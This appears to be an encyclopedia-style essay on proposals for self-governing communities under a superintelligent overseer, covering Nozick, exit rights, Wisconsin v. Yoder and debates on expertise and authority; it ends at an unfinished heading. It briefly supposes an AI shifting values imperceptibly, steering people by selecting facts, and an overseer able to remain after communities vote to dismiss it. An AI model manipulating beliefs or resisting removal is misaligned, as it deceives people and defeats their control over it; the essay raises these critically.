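# Self-governing communities under a superintelligent overseer: proposals, legitimacy and the risk of imposed values

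## The proposed arrangement and the questions it raises

Since 2001, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly proposed a two-layer political arrangement for a world with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans and human institutions at nearly every intellectual task. In the usual version, a single superintelligence, the overseer, has enough power to enforce rules on every community and uses it to enforce a short list of base rules, such as a ban on attacking other communities. Each community decides the rest for its own members. These community rules may cover marriage, property, worship, schooling and the community's technology level, the set of technologies its members may use.

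No such AI exists yet, so all work on the subject, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Sysop" of 2001 onwards, is theoretical. The closest existing arrangement is a federal state, in which the central government runs the army and the provinces run the schools. But a central government consists of citizens, depends on taxes and can lose an election, whereas an overseer might need nothing from the communities below it to stay strong. A superintelligence that could halt any community tomorrow counts as an overseer even if it has left everyone alone for a century.

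The economist Robin Hanson splits the design of a utopia into a garden (how the members live together), a wall (how they deal with outsiders) and a world (how the community takes part in wider government). Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, applies these terms to a future of many communities. Community rules govern the garden, and base rules govern the world. The wall is harder to place, because a community may slowly lose the way of life it exists to protect if people and ideas pass through freely, but its members cannot get out if nothing passes. Hanson also lists the founding, which is how a utopia gets started. This matters a great deal for an overseer because whoever builds it can write the first base rules.

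### Why anyone proposes it

Ramsahoye claims that, among people who write about progress, effective altruism, rationalism and AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue), a world of many different communities is now the nearest thing to a consensus about a good future with advanced AI. These writers form a small, overlapping circle, and a world of many communities need not include an AI overseer. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* helps to explain their interest in such a world. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described the society that should follow. He distrusts blueprints for a perfect society because the utopias of past generations look dystopian now. He would aim instead for an intermediate state from which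 people can still steer towards something very good, and he counts communities that people may freely leave as one candidate.

The main reason for having many communities is that people disagree about how to live. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that in a free society they always would. Morton (2018), in *Pragmatism, Pluralism, and the Burdens of Judgment*, sets out his reasoning. Careful people give different weight to the same considerations, read vague concepts differently and describe complicated situations in different ways, so they can reach opposite conclusions about religion or morality without anyone reasoning badly. Rawls concluded that if a whole society goes on sharing one religion or philosophy, the state must be suppressing the alternatives, as the Inquisition did in medieval Europe. He thought that a society united on utilitarianism would need sanctions too. On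 this view, an overseer that imposed a single way of life would have to oppress people to keep it in place. But Rawls had human states in mind. Ramsahoye worries about an AI that shifts a population's values so gradually that people experience the change as voluntary, and such an AI might achieve uniformity without persecuting anyone.

People do not need a superintelligence just because they disagree. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) argues that people with incompatible values have long lived side by side with the help of conventions, norms and institutions. It proposes getting better at resolving conflicts without trying to settle the disagreements themselves.

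The arrangement includes an overseer because of a fear that some new technology could destroy civilisation. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Nick Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe compare invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, dangerous but so hard to make that only states have managed it. If glass, metal and an electric current had been enough, any small group could have destroyed a city. A black ball would be a technology that almost certainly destroys civilisation unless policing or global government reaches a historically unprecedented level. The "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the supposition that the urn holds at least one black ball. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Bostrom's caveat that arguing for the hypothesis's truth is not a primary purpose of his paper.

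The hypothesis implies a need for extraordinary policing and government, but humans might in principle provide both. Giving the work to an AI requires a further premise, for instance that no human institution could do it well enough, or that a superintelligence will hold such power anyway and should hold it under rules.

Together, the disagreement and the danger suggest where to divide the layers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which extends American federalism to the governance of AI, calls for coordination to prevent catastrophic concentrations of power and lets different societies experiment elsewhere, where diversity is beneficial. This division fits the two-layer scheme well except for the overseer, since an AI that can overrule every community would itself be an enormous concentration of power. *The Digital Gorilla* instead favours many overlapping centres of authority.

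### Value pluralism and the fact of disagreement

Value pluralism is a claim about values themselves, so no survey could establish it by showing that people disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines it as the view that there are several distinct values, which do not reduce to one another or to some "supervalue" such as happiness. The version that matters for an overseer is stronger. It holds that several real values conflict and that no single ranking of them is correct. Pluralists disagree about whether this stronger version follows from the weaker one.

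The philosopher Isaiah Berlin is the usual source for the strong view. *The Pursuit of the Ideal* argues that liberty and equality are both real goals, but that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs", so protecting the weak requires limiting the freedom of the strong. Berlin thought the idea of a world in which all good things coexist was incoherent, regardless of any practical obstacles to building one.

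One argument for pluralism, made by both Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams, starts from regret. A woman who turns down a job abroad to nurse her father may have chosen rightly and still reasonably feel that she has lost something. If the two options had differed only in how much of a single good they contained, it would be odd to regret taking the larger amount. The dispute with monists, who believe in one ultimate value, is still open. Their theory is simpler, and they can accept that many different things carry that value.

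Either claim can be true without the other. People can disagree about a question that has one right answer, as they once did about whether the Earth moves. And a society could agree unanimously on how to rank liberty and equality even if no ranking were correct. Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, therefore calls Rawls's use of the word "pluralism" misleading, since Rawls was describing disagreement among reasonable people. According to Johannsen (2021), in *Species of Pluralism in Political Philosophy*, Larmore does tentatively grant that value pluralism may help explain why reasonable people disagree, but he denies that it can justify a liberal political order.

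The justification for the two-layer arrangement depends heavily on whether people merely disagree about values or strong value pluralism is true. If they merely disagree, a superintelligence might one day work out who is right, and letting communities keep their own rules would then amount to tolerating their mistakes. If strong value pluralism is true, there is no complete ranking of values to work out, and greater intelligence would not produce one. Some communities' rules could still be unacceptable, because value pluralism does not hold that all value systems are equally true, and it allows that some ways of life are simply bad.

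### Power, authority and legitimacy

An overseer has power by definition. Whether it could also have the right to use that power is a case of the general question of political legitimacy, which Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, describe as the question of why anyone may tell anyone else what to do.

Power is the ability to get people to do things they do not want to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* describes power as working entirely through threats and offers. A mugger with a knife has power over a victim even if the victim does not think the mugger has any right to the wallet.

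Authority here means a right to give directives that others have a duty to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) uses the example of a teacher who sets homework and expects her instruction to give the students a reason to do it. If she sets exercise 12, they have to do it even if they don't find it worthwhile, and they would have had to do exercise 13 if she had set that instead. A mugger's victim has no comparable duty to obey and may run away if he can.

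Legitimacy is the property that makes a ruler's or an institution's rule rightful. If a baseball league appoints an umpire and a spectator with sharper eyes starts calling balls and strikes, the players have no duty to follow his calls, even if he is right more often than she is, because the league gave the job to her. Philip Pettit draws a similar distinction in politics. For him, a state is just if its social order promotes everyone's freedom from domination (subjection to another's uncontrolled power to interfere), and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can therefore be perfectly just and still illegitimate. Rawls, by contrast, held that just institutions are necessarily legitimate. The two views conflict over an overseer that has excellent base rules but no mandate from anybody.

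Sociologists often use "legitimacy" in another sense. For Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if its subjects believed in it, whether out of tradition, faith in the ruler or trust in the law. A superintelligence might easily gain that kind of legitimacy, since it could be very good at producing belief, but this would not settle whether its rule was rightful.

An overseer could also be in a middle position, justified in using force to stop a massacre but with no claim on anyone's obedience the rest of the time. Similarly, an army that occupies a country for good reason, such as to stop a third country's aggression, may be morally justified in using force there, yet the inhabitants owe it no obedience and may have good reason to slip away. Much AI safety research is about whether a powerful AI would do good things. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) treats that question as too narrow, and asks whether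 an AI could ever govern with proper authority. Political philosophers have disagreed since long before AI about how far superior knowledge can support a right to rule.

### Delegation

People might give an overseer its authority by delegation, in which a principal transfers a decision to an agent who is meant to act for the principal. For example, a woman who moves abroad might ask a lawyer to sell her house. She is the principal and the lawyer is her agent. He may sign the contract in her name, but he may not give away her piano. She can end the arrangement by writing to him before he has signed anything.

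Recent work on AI agents (software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) defines these limits more exactly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task, and clear boundaries to the role. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a principal who hands over a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, but keeps the authority recorded in the mandate. *Delegation Rights* (2026) covers the more modest case of people who let software use their online accounts. The user must be able to withdraw permission, because otherwise delegation starts to look like giving the account away.

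The comparison with a house-seller and her lawyer is harder to apply to an overseer keeping peace for the whole world. The seller is one person with one wish, while the overseer's principals would be billions of people, some of them children, in communities that disagree. The seller can check the lawyer's work or pay someone else to check it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* likewise judges an agent against a standard that does not come from the agent's own estimates, but it is unclear who could supply such a standard for a mind far better informed than any auditor. The seller can also dismiss the lawyer by letter, because courts and police would enforce her decision. A letter dismissing the overseer would have no such backing unless someone had arranged it in advance, so a legally revocable mandate could be permanent in practice.

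### Three communities and one overseer

Suppose three communities share a region. A farming community permits no technology later than 1900, so it has steam engines and telegraphs but no aeroplanes or computers. A nearby city permits any enhancement of body or mind that its residents want to try. A religious town between them restricts what its children are taught, because the adults want to pass on their faith undiluted. All three are under one overseer, which starts with a single base rule, a ban on attacking other communities. Everything else is a community rule unless somebody can show why it should not be.

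Four things then happen.

A member of the religious town wants to leave. Nobody has attacked another community, so the base rule does not apply. She grew up with the town's schooling, and everyone she could ask for help lives there and wants her to stay.

Researchers in the city might plan an experiment that could kill their neighbours, though they intend no harm and think an accident unlikely. It is unclear whether imposing a risk on other people counts as attacking them, or how large the risk would have to be. Only the overseer may be able to calculate that risk.

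A child in the farming community falls ill with an infection that penicillin would cure. The community's rules forbid the drug because doctors began using it decades after 1900. Unlike the parents, the child did not choose to live under those rules.

Finally, all three communities vote to dismiss the overseer, which has the power to stay and predicts that they will be at war within a generation if it leaves.

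## Self-chosen communities in political philosophy, 1974 to 2003

Philosophers proposed worlds of self-chosen communities long before anyone suggested that an AI could keep the peace between them. The best-known defence of the idea is in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick spends most of the book arguing that only a minimal state, which protects people's rights and does little else, is morally legitimate. In the last chapter, he adds that such a state would also be a "framework for utopia", because people could found any kind of community within it as long as they forced nobody to join.

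Nozick had several reasons for wanting many communities. People differ a great deal, and he found it incredible that one kind of society could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha, Frank Sinatra and Henry Ford. Like Berlin, he thought no society could have every good thing at once, and he doubted people would ever agree on a single set of trade-offs. Even if there were one best society, he doubted anyone could work out its design by thought alone. He preferred a filter, in which people try out various communities, leave or alter the ones they dislike, and copy the ones that work.

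### The imagined worlds

Nozick built the framework on a thought experiment. You imagine a world to live in, and it comes into existence with the inhabitants you gave it. Each of them has the same power as you, so they may stay or leave for a world they imagine, whose inhabitants can do the same. Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its inhabitants may leave for any other world they can imagine, and an "east-berlin" if some of them may not. An association is stable if everyone chooses to remain, which means that no member can imagine another association that they would prefer and that they believe would last.

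It follows that a stable association cannot contain a group that would do better alone. If *A* is the set of members, there is no smaller set *S* within *A* such that every member of *S* would be better off in an association of just *S*. If there were, *S* would secede. (Game theorists use a closely related idea, the core of a game, to describe bargains that no group of players could improve on by walking away.)

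A small example shows how this affects each member's share. Suppose ten people live together and produce goods worth 100 units a year, but would produce only 88 without one of them, a baker. If she takes 40, the other nine have 60 to share and could all gain by leaving together, but if she takes 12 or less, they have no reason to leave. Suppose they offer her only 7. Another association that would also gain 12 from her presence can offer 9 and still benefit, and a third can offer 11. Because people in the thought experiment can imagine as many rivals as they like, the bidding continues until it reaches 12. The baker receives exactly what she adds, which economists call her marginal contribution. Nozick took this reasoning from the theory of competitive markets, in which firms bid for workers in the same way.

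Nozick knew that this was not a proof, and he was unsure whether any stable association exists. In one of his examples, a community of *n* people produces *n*² units. If they share equally, each gets *n*, so everybody keeps leaving for a larger community. Giving people their marginal contributions would not help. The tenth member raises the total from 81 to 100, so giving all ten people 19 each would take 190 units, more than they produce. Nozick hoped that real company would be easier to arrange, since many of its benefits take nothing from anyone else, as when the baker loves living near her friends.

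If everyone in an association sincerely accepts some other principle, such as equal shares, the association follows that principle instead, and Nozick admits that the principle might be atrocious. To keep people from imagining worlds of contented slaves, he also forbids them to describe the inhabitants so that it follows logically that they want to live in that world above all others, or so that the person imagining it knows their upbringing will cause them to want it. Real parents and schools also shape what children want, and a town that raises its children to find any other life unthinkable comes close to what Nozick forbids.

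### What changes in the real world

Nozick lists four differences between the thought experiment and the actual world. In the actual world, people cannot create the companions they want, so there may be too few people for a given kind of community. Communities can attack or otherwise impinge on each other, whereas the imagined associations can only lure each other's members away. Finding out about other communities and moving to one takes effort and money. Some communities may also keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them from leaving.

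If the baker would lose 4 units by moving, a rival's offer of 12 is worth only 8 to her, and her own community can keep her for slightly more than that. If she would lose 12, the rivals give her no bargaining power. They also give her none if she has never heard of them, however easy it would be to move. So the gap between what members contribute and what their community must give them can grow as leaving gets harder.

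Nozick therefore relies on a central authority to stop communities from invading others or seizing their people and property, settle disputes that the communities could not settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. Someone would also have to make sure that children learn what other ways of life exist, though he does not explain how. He does not discuss how to control an authority strong enough to do all this, because he says he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and on checks and balances. That literature is about human governments, so it offers limited help with a superintelligent overseer.

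Nozick thought that the authority's form should remain open to improvement, but that the framework should always be voluntary. It would let an adult sell himself, but no one else, into slavery.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, by 2001 Nozick held that negative rights, or rights against having certain things done to oneself, are the only part of ethics a society may make compulsory. A base rule against attacking other communities fits this view easily, but a rule that makes somebody pay for a departing member's journey, or teach that member about the outside world, is harder to reconcile with it.

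### Communities that restrict their own members

The communities inside Nozick's framework do not have to be liberal. They may ban books, regulate sex and override members' choices for the members' own good, although he thinks a state may do none of this. A small communist community may refuse to let a member stay if he keeps his earnings. Nozick treats communities differently from states partly because people in a face-to-face community cannot avoid what offends them, while citizens of a large nation usually can, and partly because a community can jointly own its land.

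Nozick recognizes that telling people to leave is harsh when their community has changed around them. He observes that "If you don't like it here, don't join" has more force than telling someone to leave after a lifetime of friendships. He suggests that people entering a community could insist on a contract that compensates them if the community later departs from an agreed structure. They could use the money to move away. This might work well for adults who join, but people born in a community never negotiated such a contract, and most of the later dispute is about them.

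In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society, which he pictures as a sea of self-governing islands. (The blogger Scott Alexander later used the name "Archipelago" for his own scheme.) According to Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, Kukathas's view lets each community enforce its outlook on its own territory and protects dissenting members by forbidding anyone to keep them there by force. Kukathas also opposes state support to keep communities going. He rejects group rights and many of the special protections that minorities often claim, so a community can lose all its members without suffering an injustice.

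In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka had drawn a different line, between protecting a group against outsiders and letting it restrict its own members. He draws it there because he values cultures for giving people meaningful options from which to choose a life. In his view, a small nation may limit how much of its land outsiders can buy, but it may not forbid its members to change religion. Halley's *Culture Constrains* reports that Kymlicka believes most groups seeking protection only want to survive, and that a liberal has no grounds to object to that.

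Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, traces the disagreement between Kymlicka and Kukathas to their different starting principles. Kymlicka starts from autonomy, the freedom to question and revise how one lives. He supports toleration only so far as it serves autonomy, so he would not tolerate a group that denied its girls an education. Kukathas starts from toleration, which respects people's consciences and keeps the peace even when a group leaves its members little autonomy.

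Kymlicka's distinction is useful, but a single rule can belong to both of its categories. The religious town in the three-communities example restricts what its children learn. The adults see this as a defence against the much larger culture outside, and the restriction works by limiting what the town's own members know.

Outsiders may also misjudge which rules are restrictions. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear a headscarf, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarf only as subordination. An authority that had to remove every internal restriction would constantly need to make such judgements. Kymlicka himself was wary of imposing liberal rules on national minorities by force. In an essay on human rights, he argues that demanding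 them can make matters worse where relations between groups are unjust, but that where those relations are reasonably fair, indifference to human rights leaves the weak unprotected from the powerful in their own community.

### Who is able to leave

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argues in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the mere freedom to leave a patriarchal group is least useful to the members who need it most, its women and girls. Such groups often give girls less schooling than boys, marry them off young or with little say, and bring them up to doubt that they could live any other way. A woman may therefore have strong reasons to leave but lack the education, money and confidence to do it. She may also love her family and religion and not want to leave them, even if she no longer wants to live under their rules.

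Okin's answer was what she called a realistic right of exit. Cannold explains in *Multiculturalism and Feminism* that, on this view, a liberal state should tolerate a group's discrimination against women only if those women are truly free to leave and build a life elsewhere.

The baker's arithmetic suggests that when leaving is harder for some people than for others, this also affects those who stay. Suppose a brother and sister could each get 12 units elsewhere, but he would lose 3 by leaving and she would lose 11. Their community has to give him 9 to keep him but only 1 to keep her. This can happen without anyone threatening her. Making exit easier for women might therefore improve their lives in the community even if few of them left.

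Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, replies to an earlier essay by Okin. He agrees with her, against some of her critics, that feminism and multiculturalism conflict. He also defends her against the charge of cultural imperialism, since many women outside the West make the same complaints about their own traditions. But he thinks multiculturalism should take precedence, and that Okin says too little about why feminist values should. In his view, showing that a policy is bad for women does not settle whether to reject it.

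Kukathas holds that people can be free to leave a group even if they would lose a great deal. A monk who would lose his home, friends and purpose by leaving the monastery is still free to go if nobody bars the door. Kukathas (2013) keeps to this position in *Exit, freedom and gender*, on which people belong to a group for as long as they are willing to. He also worries about power, because an authority that guaranteed every woman a realistic exit would have to inspect the schools, marriages and finances of every community, and would apply its own culture's standards. He recalls that Australians once thought indigenous peoples should be allowed to die out or be "bred out", and their government was surely confident that it knew best.

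The worry is serious, and it grows with the authority's power. The argument about costs seems weaker to me than the distinction it rests on, because the monk presumably knew of other lives when he took his vows, while a girl kept from school and married at fifteen did not.

Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience but reject his account of exit. They argue that people also need the capabilities to actually leave.

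Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars are wrong to treat the problem as a choice between state intervention and exit rights. She thinks they do so because they overlook the state's own part in making women vulnerable inside minority groups, and that considering it reveals other remedies. A woman who distrusts the outside authority as much as her own elders gains little from an offer to rescue her or help her leave. She might prefer a say in her community's rules, so that she could change one of them without giving up everything else.

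### Wisconsin v. Yoder

In 1972 the United States Supreme Court had to weigh a community's survival against its children's education. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Members of the Old Order Amish, a Christian group that decides collectively which technologies to accept, took their children out after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. The state prosecuted and fined the parents. *The Accommodation Regime* recounts that the parents lost in two lower courts and won in the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The state appealed, and the United States Supreme Court ruled for the parents by seven votes to none.

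The parents argued that high school would endanger their distinct way of life. The Court agreed that the curriculum was "in sharp conflict" with Amish values. According to the National Constitution Center's summary, the Court ruled that the families' religious freedom outweighed the state's interest in two more years of schooling.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. According to Legal Dictionary's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, he objected that the Court had considered the parents' beliefs and ignored the children's. He wanted a lower court to find out what the children wanted. This would have helped a child who already wanted to go to high school, but it would have done less for one who had never had the chance to consider it, because a fourteen-year-old is unlikely to ask for a life she knows nothing about.

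The two years of schooling at stake could have prepared a child to live outside the community, and so could have encouraged her to leave it. A rule that ensures every child can leave will therefore cause some communities to lose members, and a few may not survive. According to Halley, Kymlicka criticized religious sects that withdraw their children from school. Kukathas would leave the Amish alone. But an Amish teenager who left in 1972 could at least join a large, open society with jobs and evening classes, which might not exist in a world made up entirely of self-governing communities.

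### The member who wants to leave

On Kukathas's view, the woman in the religious town is free once the town agrees not to stop her from leaving. But Nozick's communities admit only the people they want, and the freedom of association that protects the town also allows the farmers and the city to turn her away. If both refuse, she may leave but has nowhere to go. An exit right, meaning an enforceable freedom to leave and the means to do so, would therefore require at least one place that must accept anyone. The city might agree to this in return for payment, or the overseer could keep some territory open for new arrivals.

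She would also need money. Nozick asks what someone who leaves may take with her, but he does not answer. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused two expelled members of a Hutterite colony, a religious community that holds its property in common, any share of the colony's assets. Under such a rule, the woman could work in the town for thirty years and leave with nothing. Giving a full share to everyone who leaves might ruin a small town after a few departures. A fixed sum that covers a year of living costs and training would be easier to afford. But if the town pays it, the town has an incentive to keep people from leaving, and if all the communities pay, the town can pass the cost of its own poor schooling on to its neighbours.

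The town may claim that she owes it something. Nozick mentions a person whose community educated him on the explicit agreement that he would use his skills there, and another who would abandon family obligations by moving. The overseer could treat debts of the first kind as claims for money, which the town may pursue after she has gone, and disregard any promise she made as a child. If she has children, the problem is much harder, because she and the town may both want to raise them and no payment would settle that. Nozick also mentions a leaver whom the community wants to punish for an offence. The overseer would have to check that the offence is something other than wanting to leave, or the town could keep anyone by accusing them.

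She first has to know that she has a choice. For that, she would need a private way to contact someone outside the town and enough education as a child to use the answer. Nozick accepted that children must somehow hear about the alternatives, but also that a community might think it vital that they not hear about the sexually free community a hundred miles away. These two demands cannot both be fully met. One compromise would let the town run its own schools as long as every child learned to read and calculate and received a plain account of the neighbouring communities at, say, sixteen.

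Much then depends on who writes that account. A superintelligence could probably make most of the town's young people leave or stay by choosing which true facts about the city to tell them. It would be safer to let the neighbouring communities, the town and former members each write part of the account.

Even with all of this in place, her parents might refuse to speak to her again, and no overseer could properly force them to. The other measures would still add a lot to a single rule against attacking other communities, because the overseer would also be enforcing rules about refuge, money, debts and schooling. Somebody would have to decide how much schooling is enough, and people in the town and the city would give very different answers.

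## Whether superior knowledge gives a right to rule: the debate before AI

In the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato argued that governing is a skill that only a few philosophers ever master, and that those few should rule. He compared a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation, and who call the one man who has learned it a useless stargazer. Plato's rulers would train and serve in lesser posts until the age of fifty, and they would own almost nothing, so that office could not make them rich.

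According to *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2008), Plato's teacher Socrates also believed that the wise have a special claim to rule, but he did not think anyone was wise enough to use it. Much of the later argument against Plato likewise depends on the assumption that no suitable rulers exist, which a superintelligence might make false.

### Dahl's case against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a wise minority "guardianship". He explains the idea in one chapter of *Democracy and its critics* (1989) and criticizes it in another. He thought guardians would need technical knowledge of how to bring about the public good, moral knowledge of what the public good is, and enough virtue to pursue it. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl considers whether public affairs have become so complex that only such people could manage them. Even in nuclear strategy, which looks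 like an ideal subject for specialists, an engineer may know exactly how accurate a missile is and have no special insight into whether a government is justified in threatening to burn a city to deter an attack.

Dahl also denied that trusting doctors and pilots commits anyone to guardianship. In *On Democracy* (1998), he distinguished letting experts make subordinate decisions from giving them the final say on major ones. A patient who lets a surgeon operate has chosen the surgeon and can still refuse the operation.

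Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, finds three arguments for democracy in Dahl's work: no elite knows moral truth better than the people do; an elite that did know it would not act on it unless the people controlled it; and only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects all three, arguing that some people inevitably have more of the virtues and skills needed to govern than others, and then questions the moral basis of universal suffrage.

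Suppose a ruler knew every relevant fact, never reasoned badly and could not be corrupted. Dahl's argument about control would be much weaker, because the people would have no misconduct to prevent. His doubts about moral knowledge would also be partly answered, since this ruler would know the correct answers to questions about liberty and equality, if there are any. But if strong value pluralism is true, somebody would still have to choose how to rank values, and being well informed would not entitle the ruler to make that choice for everyone else.

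The people would also have to find out that they had such a ruler. A clever and corrupt candidate would claim to be incorruptible too, and might pass any test that ordinary people could devise. The ruler's perfect knowledge does not solve this problem, because the people do not share that knowledge.

Dahl's remaining objection applies even to a ruler without defects. He thought that people learn to act as morally responsible adults partly by governing themselves, and that they cannot learn this if someone else makes every important decision, however well. A wise guardian might agree and leave most decisions to the people, much as an overseer would let communities make their own rules. But the people would then govern themselves only by the guardian's permission, and it could take back any decision it thought they were handling badly.

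### Raz's normal justification thesis

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that superior judgement could give one person authority over another, but only under certain conditions. He set out his test, the normal justification thesis, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The normal way to show that person A has authority over person B is to show that B is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" (other than A's directives) if he accepts A's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to follow those reasons directly.

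Raz combined the test with two other claims. First, A's directives should rest on reasons B already has. A tax law, for instance, should help people contribute the fair share they ought to contribute anyway. Second, once A has issued a directive, B should treat it as replacing those reasons rather than weigh it alongside them. Raz called this account the service conception of authority, because on this view authorities exist to help their subjects do what they already have reason to do.

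He also recognized, in his independence condition, that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Alf, who would have better friendships if a team of government psychologists chose his friends. It might still be better for Alf to choose them himself, and if so, the psychologists have no authority over the choice, despite their better judgement.

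### Seventy right decisions or ninety-five

Suppose a farmer faces a hundred decisions, each between two options, one of which the reasons favour. She would choose that option 70 times on her own and 95 times if she followed a certain expert. If nothing else matters, she should follow him, and on Raz's view his directives would give her a duty to act on them.

The numbers also help explain why Raz wanted directives to replace a person's own reasons. If the farmer overrules the expert in 20 of the decisions because she feels sure of herself, she can correct at most his 5 mistakes and will spoil at least 15 right answers, so her score falls to 85 or lower. Even the fact that she disagrees with him is evidence that she is wrong. She is wrong in 30 decisions and he is wrong in 5. If their mistakes never coincide, they disagree 35 times, and he is right in 30 of them. If some mistakes coincide,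 he is right in an even larger share of their disagreements. Raz did allow people to disregard a directive that is clearly mistaken, since they can notice such cases without reopening all the others.

The expert may have authority over only some of the hundred decisions. Perhaps 10 of them concern a steep field that the farmer has worked for thirty years, and she gets all 10 right while he gets only 5. He gets all of the other 90 right and she gets 60, so he scores 95 overall and she scores 70. She would score 100 by following him on the 90 and her own judgement about the field. On Raz's view, authority is piecemeal in this way, and it also varies from person to person. A neighbour who scores 97 alone has no duty to follow the expert at all. Raz therefore doubted that any state has the authority over everybody and everything that states claim.

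A total of 95 correct decisions also doesn't measure how bad the mistakes are. If one of the expert's 5 errors would make the farmer lose her farm and all 30 of hers are trivial, she should keep deciding for herself. If some of the decisions are about whom to marry or what to believe, the independence condition may exclude them from the expert's authority even if he would choose better.

Someone also has to judge the adviser's decisions. Farmers can check farming advice by weighing the harvest, but a religious town and a secular city would judge the same decision about schooling differently, so an adviser might score 95 in the city and 40 in the town. If strong value pluralism is true, some decisions have no right answer to score the adviser against.

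The farmer might also have no way of knowing the expert's score. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, asks whether Raz required people to have a reliable belief that an authority meets his conditions. In a 2006 article Raz wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable", which suggests that he did. Elsewhere he seems to allow a government to promote the good life among citizens who have false beliefs about the good. Kirby argues that Raz cannot hold both positions. If people must reliably believe that an authority meets the conditions, then following it is compatible with relying on their own judgement, but a government has no authority over citizens who reasonably fail to see its merits. Without the requirement, people could have a duty to obey a ruler whose qualifications they cannot check.

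### Whether the farmer owes the expert obedience

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's test does not establish a right to rule. In his example, a client would make more money by following her financial adviser's instructions. She may be foolish to ignore them, but she is not answerable to him, and he has no standing to demand that she comply. Raz replied that his test was meant only to show when somebody has a duty, and that people can have duties they do not owe to the person giving the orders. He might also have said that the client is free not to care about money. Both replies defend the thesis but make it less useful to a would-be ruler, who usually wants to claim that people must answer to him.

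The political philosopher Thomas Christiano found a more troubling case. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He knows he would run it worse than any other candidate, so he can slow production by taking the job and following orders. He therefore complies better with his own reasons by treating their orders as binding, and under Raz's test they seem to have authority over him. One proposed repair adds that an authority must be trustworthy and accept the responsibility that comes with giving orders. This excludes the Nazis, but adopting it means conceding that better results for the person who obeys are not enough to establish authority.

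Other critics doubt the test even in ordinary politics. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, argues that the test is wrong both about when individuals have reason to accept an authority and about when a state is legitimate. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test does not explain what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. That is the right question for the farmer, who is deciding whom to follow, but an expert who wants to send in the police when she ignores him must also justify using force.

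### Estlund's distinction between experts and bosses

Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. His reply is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise alone can provide one.

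Estlund breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims: some political decisions are better than others by standards independent of how they were made, a few people know these standards better than the rest, and their knowledge entitles them to rule. He grants the first two, though many democrats deny one or the other. A civil rights campaigner believes that racist laws are unjust whatever the voters decide, and Estlund does not want a theory that implies she is simply confused. He also points out that if fairness were all that mattered, people could settle elections by tossing a coin, which gives everybody an equal chance of affecting the outcome and costs much less. People expect voting to produce better decisions than a coin would.

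So Estlund has to deny that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. He proposes that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A view can qualify even if it is false. Atheism qualifies, for example, so the pope may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine even if he really knows God's will. The view that one race should rule another does not qualify, so a racist's objection to equal rights carries no weight. Estlund thinks that whenever somebody claims that a particular group has better political judgement than everyone else, some qualified point of view will reject the claim.

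People could also reasonably reject majority rule. Estlund accepts that democracy needs justification, but he thinks giving some people permanent power over others needs more justification. A voter who loses today may win next year, whereas someone without a vote is permanently under the voters' rule. This distinction would count heavily against an overseer that no one could replace.

Estlund's argument is less secure where superiority is obvious. Nobody could reasonably deny that a good chess program plays better than a beginner. If a superintelligence had forecast epidemics and accidents correctly for a century, a person who dismissed its forecasts might eventually resemble the cranks whose objections Estlund disregards. Whether they would is uncertain, because he gives no complete account of which views qualify. When the city in the three-communities example plans its dangerous experiment,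 its neighbours might have no reasonable ground to doubt the overseer's estimate that they have a one in ten thousand chance of being killed in an accident. But they could accept that number and still reasonably disagree with the overseer about whether the city may impose the risk.

### Acceptable reasons and visible equality

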